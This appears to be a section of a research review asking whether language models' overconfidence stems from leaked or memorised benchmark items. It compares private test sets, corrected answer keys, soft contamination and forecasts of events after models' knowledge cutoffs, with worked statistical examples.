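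In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on science questions, varying the share that it could already answer. When it trained on questions it already knew, its accuracy on the test set stopped rising after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising and ended above 85% on average for both right and wrong answers. When it trained on questions it did not know, confidence and accuracy rose together. Calibration on two other question sets followed the same pattern. A model can know an answer without having memorised the question, so these results concern familiar material in general. The fine-tuning also concentrated on a narrow set of questions, and a few leaked items scattered through trillions of tokens may not have the same effect.

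### What a private test can and cannot expose

A held-out private dataset contains no leaked items, so it gives a direct estimate of overconfidence on clean items. If misplaced recall, repeated falsehoods or familiarity causes most of the overconfidence, it should be small on private questions that resemble no public question and avoid subjects on which false claims are common. If carried-over certainty is the cause, overconfidence will be just as large on private questions as on other clean ones.

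Researchers therefore can't tell from a private test whether a model's overconfidence carried over from memorised items or is unrelated to memorisation. Overconfidence that carried over counts as intrinsic, although memorisation produced it. To identify the origin, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the memorised items and compare the gap between confidence and accuracy on the same clean questions.

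Secret questions can also resemble the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes new questions whose source material is in the training data, and new questions that follow a very common template. A private test based on public textbooks could therefore still trigger misplaced recall or repeated falsehoods. Researchers could test for misplaced recall by writing some private questions that resemble famous ones and others that do not. A wide gap between confidence and accuracy on the first kind and a narrow one on the second would point to misplaced recall.

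### Models trained with and without leaked sentences

Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs of models in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*. They studied LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings used to test speech recognition. Nearly two thirds of its evaluation sentences are in the Pile, a widely used training corpus. Public models trained on the Pile gave these leaked sentences slightly higher probabilities than the others. But simple word-sequence models that had not been trained on any of the sentences did too, so the leaked ones were probably more predictable anyway. Any comparison of leaked and clean items within a single model has this weakness.

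The researchers therefore trained pairs of models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, adding 82 books that contain LibriSpeech sentences to the training text of one model in each pair. The leaked sentences were always more probable under the model trained on those books. In one pair, the leak lowered perplexity from 126.3 to 123.8. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per word, so this drop means a typical word became about 2% more probable. Adding 82 other books lowered perplexity by only 0.6, so the effect did not come from training on more books. Sentences that had not leaked often became slightly less probable.

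Tseng and colleagues then built speech recognisers from some of these models. With the largest model, leaked sentences were again more probable, but error rates barely changed. The probabilities that rose were those of the correct sentences, and raising them makes a wrong transcription less certain, if anything. The experiment therefore shows that a tiny leak can shift a model's probabilities, but not that it produces confident errors.

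The length of an answer also affects how much confidence memorisation produces. A model can give every token of a long memorised solution a very high probability and still rarely reproduce the whole solution when it samples tokens in proportion to their probability. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the model will reproduce a solution of 100 tokens in 37% of runs and one of 400 tokens in 2%. Schaeffer and colleagues compared this kind of sampling with always choosing the most probable token. Sampling cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in models that had seen many copies of the test, but only by about half in those that had seen ten or fewer.

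### When memory is too small

Limited memory could produce confident errors even if no test item had leaked. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* proves a theorem about a model that judges whether statements are true. The theorem assumes that the facts are random, like phone numbers, so the model can't use patterns to infer them, and that plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones. It also assumes a closed world, in which every statement outside the set of known facts counts as false, and a model that achieves the lowest error, measured by log loss, that its memory allows.

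A model with too little memory might be expected to forget some facts or give them middling probabilities. The theorem shows that the best strategy is instead to give every fact the same high confidence, x\*. A share q\* of the false statements gets exactly the same confidence, and the rest get zero:

x\* = exp(−ε₁)

q\* = ε₀ / (−ln(1 − x\*))

Here ε₁ is the average log loss on true statements and ε₀ is the average on false ones. The memory required is log₂(1/q\*) bits per fact, so a model with 4 bits per fact has a q\* of 1/16. No confidence threshold can remove these errors without also removing the facts, because both have the same scores.

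Whether these confident errors amount to overconfidence depends on the ratio of true to false statements in the test. If q\* is 1/16 and training gives equal weight to true and false statements, the best value of x\* is 16/17, or 94%. On a test with 16 true and 16 false statements, the model would on average give 94% to all the true ones and to one false one. Since 16 of those 17 are true, it is perfectly calibrated at that level. On a test with 16 true and 160 false statements, the same model would on average give 94% to all the true ones and to ten false ones. It would then be overconfident, because only 16 of those 26, or 62%, are true.

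Experiments partly confirm the prediction. Small networks learned to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters and gave some false strings scores in the same high range as the true ones. A Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, trained further on 10,000 identification or book numbers, stored 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. In both cases the models learned from statements labelled true or false, which is not how base models learn.

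This explanation differs from leakage because the errors come from having too little memory for the facts. They would persist on private questions, since the model can accept false statements it has never seen. The theorem does not cover logic puzzles or other problems that a model can solve by reasoning, so it can explain only part of the overconfidence that tests have found.

### Why leakage may matter little in heavily trained models

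Leaked test questions can stop giving a model an advantage if it trains on enough other text. Bordt and colleagues included test questions 12 times in the training data of a model with 124 million parameters. When they trained it on twice the "Chinchilla" amount of text (a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter), it was 18 points more accurate on these questions than on unseen ones. With 15 times the Chinchilla amount, there was no clear difference. In another run, they inserted questions up to 144 times early in training, and the advantage disappeared after further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text.

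The same happened in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Showing it test questions four times raised its accuracy on them by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of its remaining training. Many current models train for long enough to forget in this way; Llama 3 70B reportedly had more than ten times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the forgetting experiment and still found a significant effect for questions shown 144 times, although differences between the groups of questions may explain it.

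Tseng and colleagues found no such dilution when they increased the training text from 15 to 60 billion tokens. But 60 billion is only about twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount for their smallest model, and perplexity can reveal traces of memorisation too weak to affect accuracy.

*The Contamination Paradox* proposes that leakage has a large effect in some models and almost none in others because memorisation depends on a model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorising the test reduces its overall training loss). Adding clean text weakens the incentive because the test becomes a smaller share of the training data. The comparison of open models in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) fits this account. Larger models could reproduce a larger share of their training passages, but OLMo 3,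 which had more training text, reproduced a smaller share than OLMo 2 models of the same size.

However, forgetting can be incomplete. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of two test sets near the start of 25 billion tokens of additional training. By the end, the models had almost no advantage on the leaked questions, but after further training on clean examples of the same kinds of task, an advantage of 2 to 4 points reappeared in nearly every case. The timing of a leak also matters. In *Gaperon* (2025), adding complete test sets late in training substantially affected the final scores.

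The effect of leakage varies between models, so it has to be assessed separately for each one. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counted every recited item as wrong, the average score over 20 tests fell by 16.6 points for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base and by 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. If a model has forgotten the leaked items and is still overconfident, recall of those items cannot be the cause. Repeated falsehoods are harder to rule out as a cause in this way, because a larger training corpus is likely to contain more copies of them.

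### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own, assuming that leaked and clean items are equally difficult and that the model has retained the leaked items. Intrinsic overconfidence in which memory plays no role predicts the same results as carried-over certainty. Only changing the training data would distinguish the two. Removing the memorised items, or repeating them less often, should narrow the gap on clean items if the certainty carried over from them, and leave it unchanged otherwise.

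| Explanation | Confidence on leaked items | Accuracy on leaked items | Confidence on clean items | Accuracy on clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, with no role for memory | High | High | High | Well below confidence |
| Misplaced recall | High | High | High on items that resemble a memorised one | Low on those items, close to confidence on others |
| Repeated falsehoods | High | High, unless the false version is more common | High on subjects with common false claims | Low on those subjects, close to confidence on others |
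| Familiarity without the answer | High | Little better than on clean items | Lower than on leaked items | Close to confidence |
| Carried-over certainty | High | High | High | Well below confidence |
| Limited memory for random facts | High for known facts | High | High for a share of false statements | Falls as the share of false statements in the test rises |

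## Does overconfidence remain on private or newly written questions?

Most of the models tested on private or newly written questions remained overconfident even though they had no leaked answers to recall, some by more than 20 points. Measuring how much leakage changes their overconfidence is harder, because it requires a public and a private set of questions that differ only in whether the model could have seen them.

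### How the comparison works

Researchers write new questions or take them from unpublished records, such as a company's files or a laboratory's results, and match them to a public test in topic, answer format, length and difficulty. Difficulty is the hardest to match, because writers are poor judges of how hard their own questions are. It is better to compare difficulty by giving both sets to people who have seen neither, or to an older model whose training ended before the public test came out.

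The model then answers both sets with the same prompt and settings and without web search, since a different prompt alone can change the measured confidence. The researchers also need to apply the same rule for unusable replies to both sets, because dropping more of them from one set would change the accuracy measured on that set.

For each answer, the researchers take the model's confidence and subtract 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. If these differences have a standard deviation of s over n questions, the standard error of the overconfidence gap is:

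SE = s / √n

The standard error of the difference between two gaps is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Suppose a model answers 400 questions of each kind, with these results:

| | Public | Private | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.029 |
| Mean confidence | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 | under 0.01 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.10 | 0.23 | +0.13 | 0.029 |

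Confidence hardly changed, but accuracy fell by 5.2 standard errors and the gap between the two widened by 4.5, so chance is a poor explanation for either the fall or the wider gap. These standard errors assume that confidence varies little from question to question, so that nearly all the variation comes from answers being right or wrong.

The model's 23-point gap between confidence and accuracy on the private questions is ten standard errors above zero. The model is therefore overconfident on questions it cannot have memorised, and removing every leaked item from the public test would not make it look calibrated. If its confidence on the private questions had been 0.72 instead of 0.93, the gap would have been only 2 points, and familiarity with the public questions would have been a plausible cause of its overconfidence on them.

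The 13-point difference between the gaps is harder to interpret, because either leakage or question difficulty could produce it. If 60% of the public questions had leaked, and the model got 95% of those right with a confidence of 96%, its accuracy and confidence on the other 40% could exactly match those on the private set. But the same numbers could arise without leakage if the private questions were harder, because overconfidence tends to increase with difficulty (the hard-easy effect).

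Testing an older model can help separate these explanations because both sets are new to it. If its accuracy is also about 15 points lower on the private questions, they are probably harder. If it does equally well on both sets, leakage is more likely. Neither result would explain the 23 points of overconfidence on the private set, which could still come from certainty carried over from memorised items.

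An early study, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), compared models' accuracy, but not their confidence, on public and new questions. It introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems, to measure how far models had overfitted to the public test GSM8K. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger in models that were more likely to generate GSM8K problems, which suggests that the test had leaked into their training data. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

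Even if a model's confidence had stayed the same, an 8% drop in accuracy would have widened the gap between the two by at most 8 points. Sun and colleagues measured gaps of about 20 to 60 points on their generated problems, so leakage on this scale would not account for most of the overconfidence they found. However, some later models, such as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, have memorised far more of GSM8K.

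### New drawings and unpublished records

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on five tasks, three of which used new questions about existing facts or images. The researchers avoided questions that were easy to look up. Oppenheimer told Carnegie Mellon University that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web and given a perfect answer with perfectly calibrated confidence.

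In the first of these three tasks, the models guessed what sketches showed. Five amateur artists drew the sketches by hand for the study, spending no more than 20 seconds on each. The images were therefore new, but the words they illustrated came from an existing online word generator for the game Pictionary.

For another task, the researchers wrote trivia questions whose answers take some work to find online. One question was whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 did).

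The closest thing to a held-out private dataset was 30 questions about an unnamed American university. Official sources at the university supplied unpublished figures on sports teams' grades and students' ratings of courses, and a research assistant collected prices in the campus bookshop. The models had to say, for example, whether the women's basketball team had higher or lower grades than the men's. Guessing would get half of these questions right.

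Each chatbot did the drawing task 30 times and the other two tasks 100 times each. After each task, it estimated how many answers it had got right. The table gives this estimate followed by the actual accuracy, both as percentages.

| | Drawings | Trivia | University data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80 / 63 | 78 / 63 | 76 / 54 |
| Gemini | 72 / 5 | 75 / 45 | 67 / 56 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 68 / 73 | 68 / 64 |
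| Claude Haiku | not tested | 62 / 60 | 58 / 47 |
| People | 64 / 62 | 44 / 52 | 56 / 52 |

On the university questions, ChatGPT was overconfident by 22 points although it did little better than guessing. Gemini and Haiku were overconfident by 11 or 12 points, and Sonnet by only 3. Memorised answers cannot explain this overconfidence, but its size varied widely between models. The models' confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.58.

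Gemini's result on the drawings is the most extreme. It predicted that it would recognise ten of the 20 sketches, recognised about one, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14. ChatGPT also became more overconfident after the task, whereas people's estimates became more accurate.

ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered both the trivia and the university questions, which allows a rough comparison between public and private facts. All the questions were new, but the facts behind the trivia were online and most of those about the university were not. ChatGPT's accuracy was 8 points lower on the university questions, and its estimate of its own accuracy was 2 points lower. Haiku's accuracy was 13 points lower and its estimate was 4 points lower.

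This resembles the worked example, but the evidence is much weaker. The tests had only 22 and 30 scored questions, and asking each question 100 times does not add to the sample of questions. The standard error of the difference in accuracy could be as high as 14 points, which is larger than either drop. The topics also differed, and one set may have been harder.

Models are not always overconfident on new questions. Cash and colleagues also asked for predictions of American football results and Oscar winners, whose outcomes no model could have memorised. ChatGPT's estimate of its accuracy on the football games was 67%, and its actual accuracy was 66%. Gemini's average estimate for the Oscars was 6.13 correct winners out of nine, which matched its actual average. Results on Sánchez's newly created financial documents were also mixed across models from 2026.

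### A test made of questions that models got wrong

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger set of new questions, which test advanced academic knowledge. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to it, and it has 2,500 public questions and a private set for detecting overfitting. The first models tested predate its release, so they could not have learned the public questions from the released test.

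The models answered each question and stated a confidence from 0% to 100%. Phan and colleagues report root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in ECE.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Used to select questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | Yes |
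| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 | Yes |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | Yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 | 87 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 | 73 | No |
| o3-mini | 13.4 | 80 | No |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that calibration error alone is a poor measure of false answers. A model that always stated 0% confidence would have an error of zero if it was always wrong and 100 if it was always right. But GPT-4o's accuracy was 2.7%, so its error of 89 can only come from overconfidence. It must typically have stated a confidence of around 90%.

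These figures overstate how overconfident the models are in general, because the organisers selected questions that models had failed. They kept a short-answer question only if every model in the filter got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 90% confidence to 1,000 answers and gets 900 right. On a test made up of only the 100 questions it got wrong, the same model would have 90% confidence and 0% accuracy.

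The last column of the table gives some idea of the size of this effect. Grok 2, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were not used to select the questions, yet their calibration errors were between 73 and 87. Choosing questions that a model itself got wrong therefore cannot explain most of the overconfidence. But models tend to make the same mistakes, so questions that GPT-4o got wrong were probably unusually misleading for the others too.

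The scoring method may also inflate the errors. Phan and colleagues used another model to extract each stated confidence and told it to record 100 if the reply contained none, so every wrong answer without a stated confidence counted as a completely confident mistake.

### When the answer key is wrong

If the answer key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. This matters most on difficult questions, where few people can check the key. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers in Humanity's Last Exam. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

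In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the corrections affected only the explanation of the answer, which isn't used in scoring. They then compared models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions. The last two columns below cover only the questions whose wording or answer they changed.

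| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Calibration error, all questions | Accuracy, changed questions | Calibration error, changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33 → 43 | 45 → 36 | 14 → 52 | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 → 47 | 40 → 32 | 20 → 50 | 59 → 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 → 48 | 56 → 49 | 19 → 49 | 74 → 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 → 36 | 56 → 46 | 8 → 47 | 70 → 28 |

About four-fifths of GPT-5.2's original calibration error remained after the faulty questions were corrected. The faulty wording had also lowered the models' confidence, which rose by about 2 to 11 points after Zhai and colleagues repaired it.

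The corrections may be biased in the models' favour. Experts made the final decisions, but they saw answers and proposed repairs from leading models, and strong disagreement between the models and the answer key could prompt another review. If this process caught mistakes that counted against the models more often than mistakes that helped them, the corrected calibration errors are too low. The 689 uncertain questions could raise or lower the figures.

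Errors in the answer key are a particular risk for private tests. After Humanity's Last Exam came out, its organisers paid outsiders to find mistakes in the public questions. Nobody can do that for questions that have to stay secret, so a private set may have more errors in its key, which would make the questions look harder and the models look more overconfident.

### What happened after the public questions came out

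Once the public questions were online, developers could train on them, deliberately or not. The journal version of the test, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), therefore lists later models separately. GPT-5, for example, had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50, both far better than those of the earlier models. The improvement could come from greater knowledge, better calibration or memorised questions.

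Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* shows further progress. In November 2026 the top model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. Two models with almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, had calibration errors of 20 and 51, so difficult questions alone evidently do not make a model badly calibrated.

Scale Labs does not report results for the private questions, though these could show how much the release mattered. According to Scale Labs, the private questions match the public ones in quality and difficulty and went through the same selection. If recent models were much less accurate on the private questions but just as confident, memorisation would be hiding overconfidence on the public test.

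We therefore still lack a comparison of models' confidence on matched public and private questions. GSM1k provided matched questions but compared accuracy, while Cash and colleagues measured confidence but had no matched public test. HLE's private set is also shrinking. In September 2026 the organisers moved some of its harder questions into HLE-Rolling, an updated version of the public test, so those questions can no longer serve as a private control.

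### Keeping questions private

Testing a model on a private question can leak the question, because the company that runs the model may keep the conversation and train on it. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, by Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), has 57 physics problems, ranging from undergraduate exercises to steps in research papers. To limit leaks, they published only ten problems with solutions and kept the rest private, offering to run other people's models on them by arrangement.

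Chung and colleagues generally used OpenAI's programming interface (API) because, at the time, OpenAI added conversations from its chat interface to its training data but not API requests. Early in the project, they had entered some problems into the chat interface, but never the expert solutions.

A later model may thus have seen some of the questions without their answers. If the familiar wording raises its confidence but not its accuracy, testing on the private set will make the model look more overconfident than it is on unseen questions.

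Keeping questions private does not guarantee that they are new. Almost half of Chung and colleagues' problems were new, but others came from the researchers' own courses, and a few came from recent publications. A footnote in a published paper gives the solution to one research-level problem, without the steps. The researchers changed problems so that a web search would not find the answers, but they acknowledge that models can solve some hard problems by recalling obscure literature.

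TPBench reports accuracy but not confidence, and its small size would limit any comparison of its public and private problems. If the worked example had used ten public and 50 private questions instead of 400 of each, the standard error of the difference between the gaps would be 13 points, so chance could easily produce a 13-point difference. The ten public problems are also spread evenly over five difficulty levels, and the private ones are not, so researchers would have to compare the sets level by level.

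### New questions of a familiar kind

A question can be new even though the training data already contains the same content in different words. Researchers call this soft contamination. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched OLMo 3's training data for passages equivalent in meaning to questions from public tests. The data they searched included 1% of the text used for the base model and all the data used for later training. They used one model to find similar texts and another to judge whether they were duplicates.

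They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a set from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Ordinary filters miss many of these duplicates because they look for matching strings of words. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that tolerates changes in wording, and lists 36 test questions that only this tool flagged. Manual checks confirmed that several matched the training text in meaning.

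Soft contamination affects private tests because learning from one question can help a model answer others of the same type. Spiesberger and colleagues trained OLMo 3 further on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test with no duplicates in the original training data. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half they had held back, but did not improve on another test of similar reasoning.

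The results depended on the test. For MBPP, training on exact copies of half the problems raised accuracy by 17 points on those problems and by 2 on the others. Training on reworded versions raised it by 9 points on the same half and by 7 on the others. Training on reworded puzzles from a third test, ZebraLogic, hardly helped, and one version made the model worse.

A model can be equally accurate on the public and private halves of a test even if the public half affected its training, because it may have learned how to answer that type of question and improved on both. This is a particular concern for Humanity's Last Exam, whose private questions have the same format and went through the same selection as the public ones.

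The effect on overconfidence is less certain, because these experiments measured only accuracy. If practice on similar questions raises accuracy more than confidence, a private test will make the model look less overconfident than it is on unfamiliar tasks. But confidence may instead rise more than accuracy, as it did when Wang and colleagues trained a model on questions it could already answer.

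*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), another version of the same study, recommends adding a control test from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. A study of overconfidence would then measure confidence on three sets: the public questions, private questions of the same type, and questions from the same field in a different style. If confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points on both the public and private sets but by 25 on the control, the private questions would probably have been too similar to the public ones to reveal the problem. The researchers would still have to check that the control was not simply harder.

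## Does it remain on events after the knowledge cutoff?

A model cannot have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after its training data ended, so researchers can test it on such events without having to keep the questions secret. Cash and colleagues used football games and Oscar winners, and larger studies compare forecasts of events from before and after the knowledge cutoff.

If models are nearly certain because they remember outcomes, their confidence should fall along with their accuracy on events after the knowledge cutoff. If their accuracy falls but their confidence stays high, recall of the answers cannot be the cause of that confidence. As with private questions, though, the certainty may still have carried over from memorised items.

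### Forecasts before and after the cutoff

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus (the paper also gives the number as 470). Of these, 201 resolved before the earliest model's knowledge cutoff and 276 after the latest. The models' mean Brier score was 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. On the newer questions, they therefore did barely better than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

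The newer questions were not much harder for people. Forecasts that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question had a Brier score of 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one.

The researchers also compared models with different cutoffs. Events from the last three months of 2024 came before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's, which was September 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on questions about these events, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. It is not a better forecaster in general, since it scored 0.23 on questions that were new to both models and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21. Each model's quarterly average score also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

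### Telling a model to forget

Some researchers have tried to make old questions usable by telling models to ignore everything after a certain date. Li and colleagues told their models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which preceded all the outcomes. This instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the old and new questions. The figure was 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because heavy news coverage makes those outcomes harder to ignore.

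Asking the models to reason before answering did not solve the problem. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the written reasoning on old questions referred to later events. It passed 98.8% of the reasoning from models specially trained to reason and 98.2% of the reasoning from the others. Yet the specially trained models kept a larger advantage on old questions (0.097 compared with 0.067). When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, one model started with a rough estimate of 10% to 20% based on past wars, then forecast 4%. This reasoning follows the instruction, but knowledge of the outcome may have lowered the forecast.

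Even a partial memory can improve a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaked forecast as a mixture of the forecast p₀ that the model would have made honestly and the outcome y:

p = (1 − w) · p₀ + w · y

The weight w is 0 if the model remembers nothing and 1 if it remembers the outcome perfectly. The forecast's error is multiplied by 1 − w, so its Brier score is multiplied by (1 − w)². If the model would have given 40% without any memory of an event that happened, w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the squared error from 0.36 to 0.09. Leaked outcomes can therefore hide overconfidence, because they make the forecast more accurate as well as more extreme.

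### The same Brier score with and without overconfidence

A worse Brier score after the cutoff does not by itself show that a model is overconfident. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time scores 0.24 and is perfectly calibrated. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 71% of the time also scores 0.24, but it is overconfident by 19 points. The models in Li and colleagues' study may have lost the information that separated likely events from unlikely ones, which makes the score worse by reducing its resolution component.

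In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) measured both confidence and accuracy with KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. Nel tested five models on 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' stated cutoffs. The table compares each model's mean confidence in its chosen answer with its accuracy. The last column gives the share of answers with more than 90% confidence that were wrong.

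| Model | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Overconfidence gap (points) | Wrong when over 90% confident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8 | 69.3 | +4.5 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7 | 64.3 | +9.4 | 14.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4 | 67.1 | +12.3 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1 | 65.3 | +14.8 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7 | 65.7 | +16.0 | 32.4 |

Always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time. With 300 questions, the standard error of each gap is a little under 3 points, so chance could explain the gap for Claude Opus 4.5 but is very unlikely to explain the others. Four of the five models were therefore overconfident about outcomes they could not have memorised.

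Nel reports much larger calibration errors, with an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but these probably arose because the models didn't give the number the prompt called for, which was their confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it must usually have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. The scoring therefore treated a confident, correct "no" as a confident, wrong "yes". This also weakens Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning made GPT-5.2 the worst calibrated of the five models. In the table, its gap is close to those of Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B.

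Models can be well calibrated on future events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, which gives models sources and asks them for probabilities on Kalshi events before the events resolve. On 1,367 events, the paper's five featured models had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.041 and 0.067, compared with 0.069 for the market's own prices. Some weaker models among the 23 tested had an ECE of up to 0.2. OpenAI's o3 often gave polarised probabilities, below 10% or above 90%, and these were almost always right.

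Part of the contrast with KalshiBench comes from sample size. With 300 questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. Claude Opus 4.5, which seems to have understood Nel's prompt, had an ECE of 0.120. Supplying sources, as Prophet Arena does, may also improve calibration, and so may asking for a probability without first asking for a yes or no.

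### Scientific advances on both sides of the cutoff

KalshiBench has no questions from before the cutoff, so it cannot show whether overconfidence changes at the cutoff. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration both before and after it. The study turned scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026 into questions about whether a particular result would appear by a given date, or which of four technical approaches would achieve it.

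The researchers split the calibration figures for three models and 500 results by each model's cutoff: August 2025 for GPT-5.4, July 2024 for DeepSeek R1 and January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures below are for models without web search. "True claims" are yes-or-no questions whose correct answer is yes, and "altered claims" are versions changed so that the answer should be no.

| Model | Questions | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | ECE before | ECE after |
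|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | True claims | +6.7 | +7.1 | 0.109 | 0.152 |
| GPT-5.4 | Altered claims | +33.8 | +21.1 | 0.338 | 0.211 |
| GPT-5.4 | Four options | +0.3 | −0.5 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek R1 | True claims | +21.3 | +4.5 | 0.215 | 0.221 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Altered claims | −3.9 | +14.1 | 0.497 | 0.564 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Four options | +24.6 | +33.2 | 0.252 | 0.332 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | True claims | +40.1 | +44.8 | 0.401 | 0.448 |
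| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Altered claims | +5.3 | −11.9 | 0.187 | 0.193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Four options | −5.1 | −0.8 | 0.074 | 0.040 |

The rows for true and altered claims need to be read together because Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answers "no", which makes it look extremely overconfident on true claims and much less so on altered ones. When the two kinds of claim are weighted equally, the overconfidence gap is 20 points before the cutoff and 14 after it for GPT-5.4, 23 before and 16 after for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 9 on both sides for DeepSeek R1.

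Accuracy on these yes-or-no questions was close to chance, at 47% to 49% for results published before the cutoff and 48% to 57% for those published after it. The models had therefore learned little about even the earlier results. Memorised answers cannot explain overconfidence on questions they answered no better than chance.

The size of the gap is less certain, because an altered claim counts as false when the paper's abstract does not support it. One question asks whether a method would show that a certain effect dominates in particles smaller than 2 nanometres. The researchers added the size limit, and the claim could still be true. Models that confidently agree with such claims may look more overconfident than they are. But people could do better than guessing. On 100 advances in AI, people given the same evidence as GPT-4o got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, while GPT-4o got 52.5%.

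On the four-option questions, DeepSeek R1 shows the pattern expected if overconfidence is intrinsic. Its accuracy fell from 67% before the cutoff to 57% after, but mean confidence fell only from about 92% to 90%. Chance could explain the wider gap between confidence and accuracy, since only 119 of the 500 results came before this model's cutoff. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well calibrated on the same type of question after their cutoffs, so a lack of memorised answers does not always lead to overconfidence.

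Wu and colleagues also report that models are overconfident when predicting the date of an advance, with confidence 25 to 49 points higher than their score. The score gives partial credit for dates near the right one, so these gaps do not measure calibration in the usual sense.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows a clearer separation between confidence and accuracy on factual questions. A small model answered 62% of questions about well-known earlier facts correctly, 33% about obscure earlier facts and 19.5% about facts from after its cutoff. The average probability of the tokens in its replies hardly changed, at about 89%, 86% and 87% respectively. The model declined to answer 147 of the 488 questions about later facts, and these refusals also had high token probabilities. It answered 28% of the remaining later questions correctly. As with other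 measures based on whole replies, some of the high probability reflects certainty about wording.

### When the score changes without memory

Questions from before and after a model's cutoff differ in more than whether the model could have memorised the answers. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Claude Opus 4.1, with a cutoff listed as March 2025, scored 0.211 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.183 on those that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards (lower is better). Its score improved after the cutoff, although being unable to recall the answers should have made it worse.

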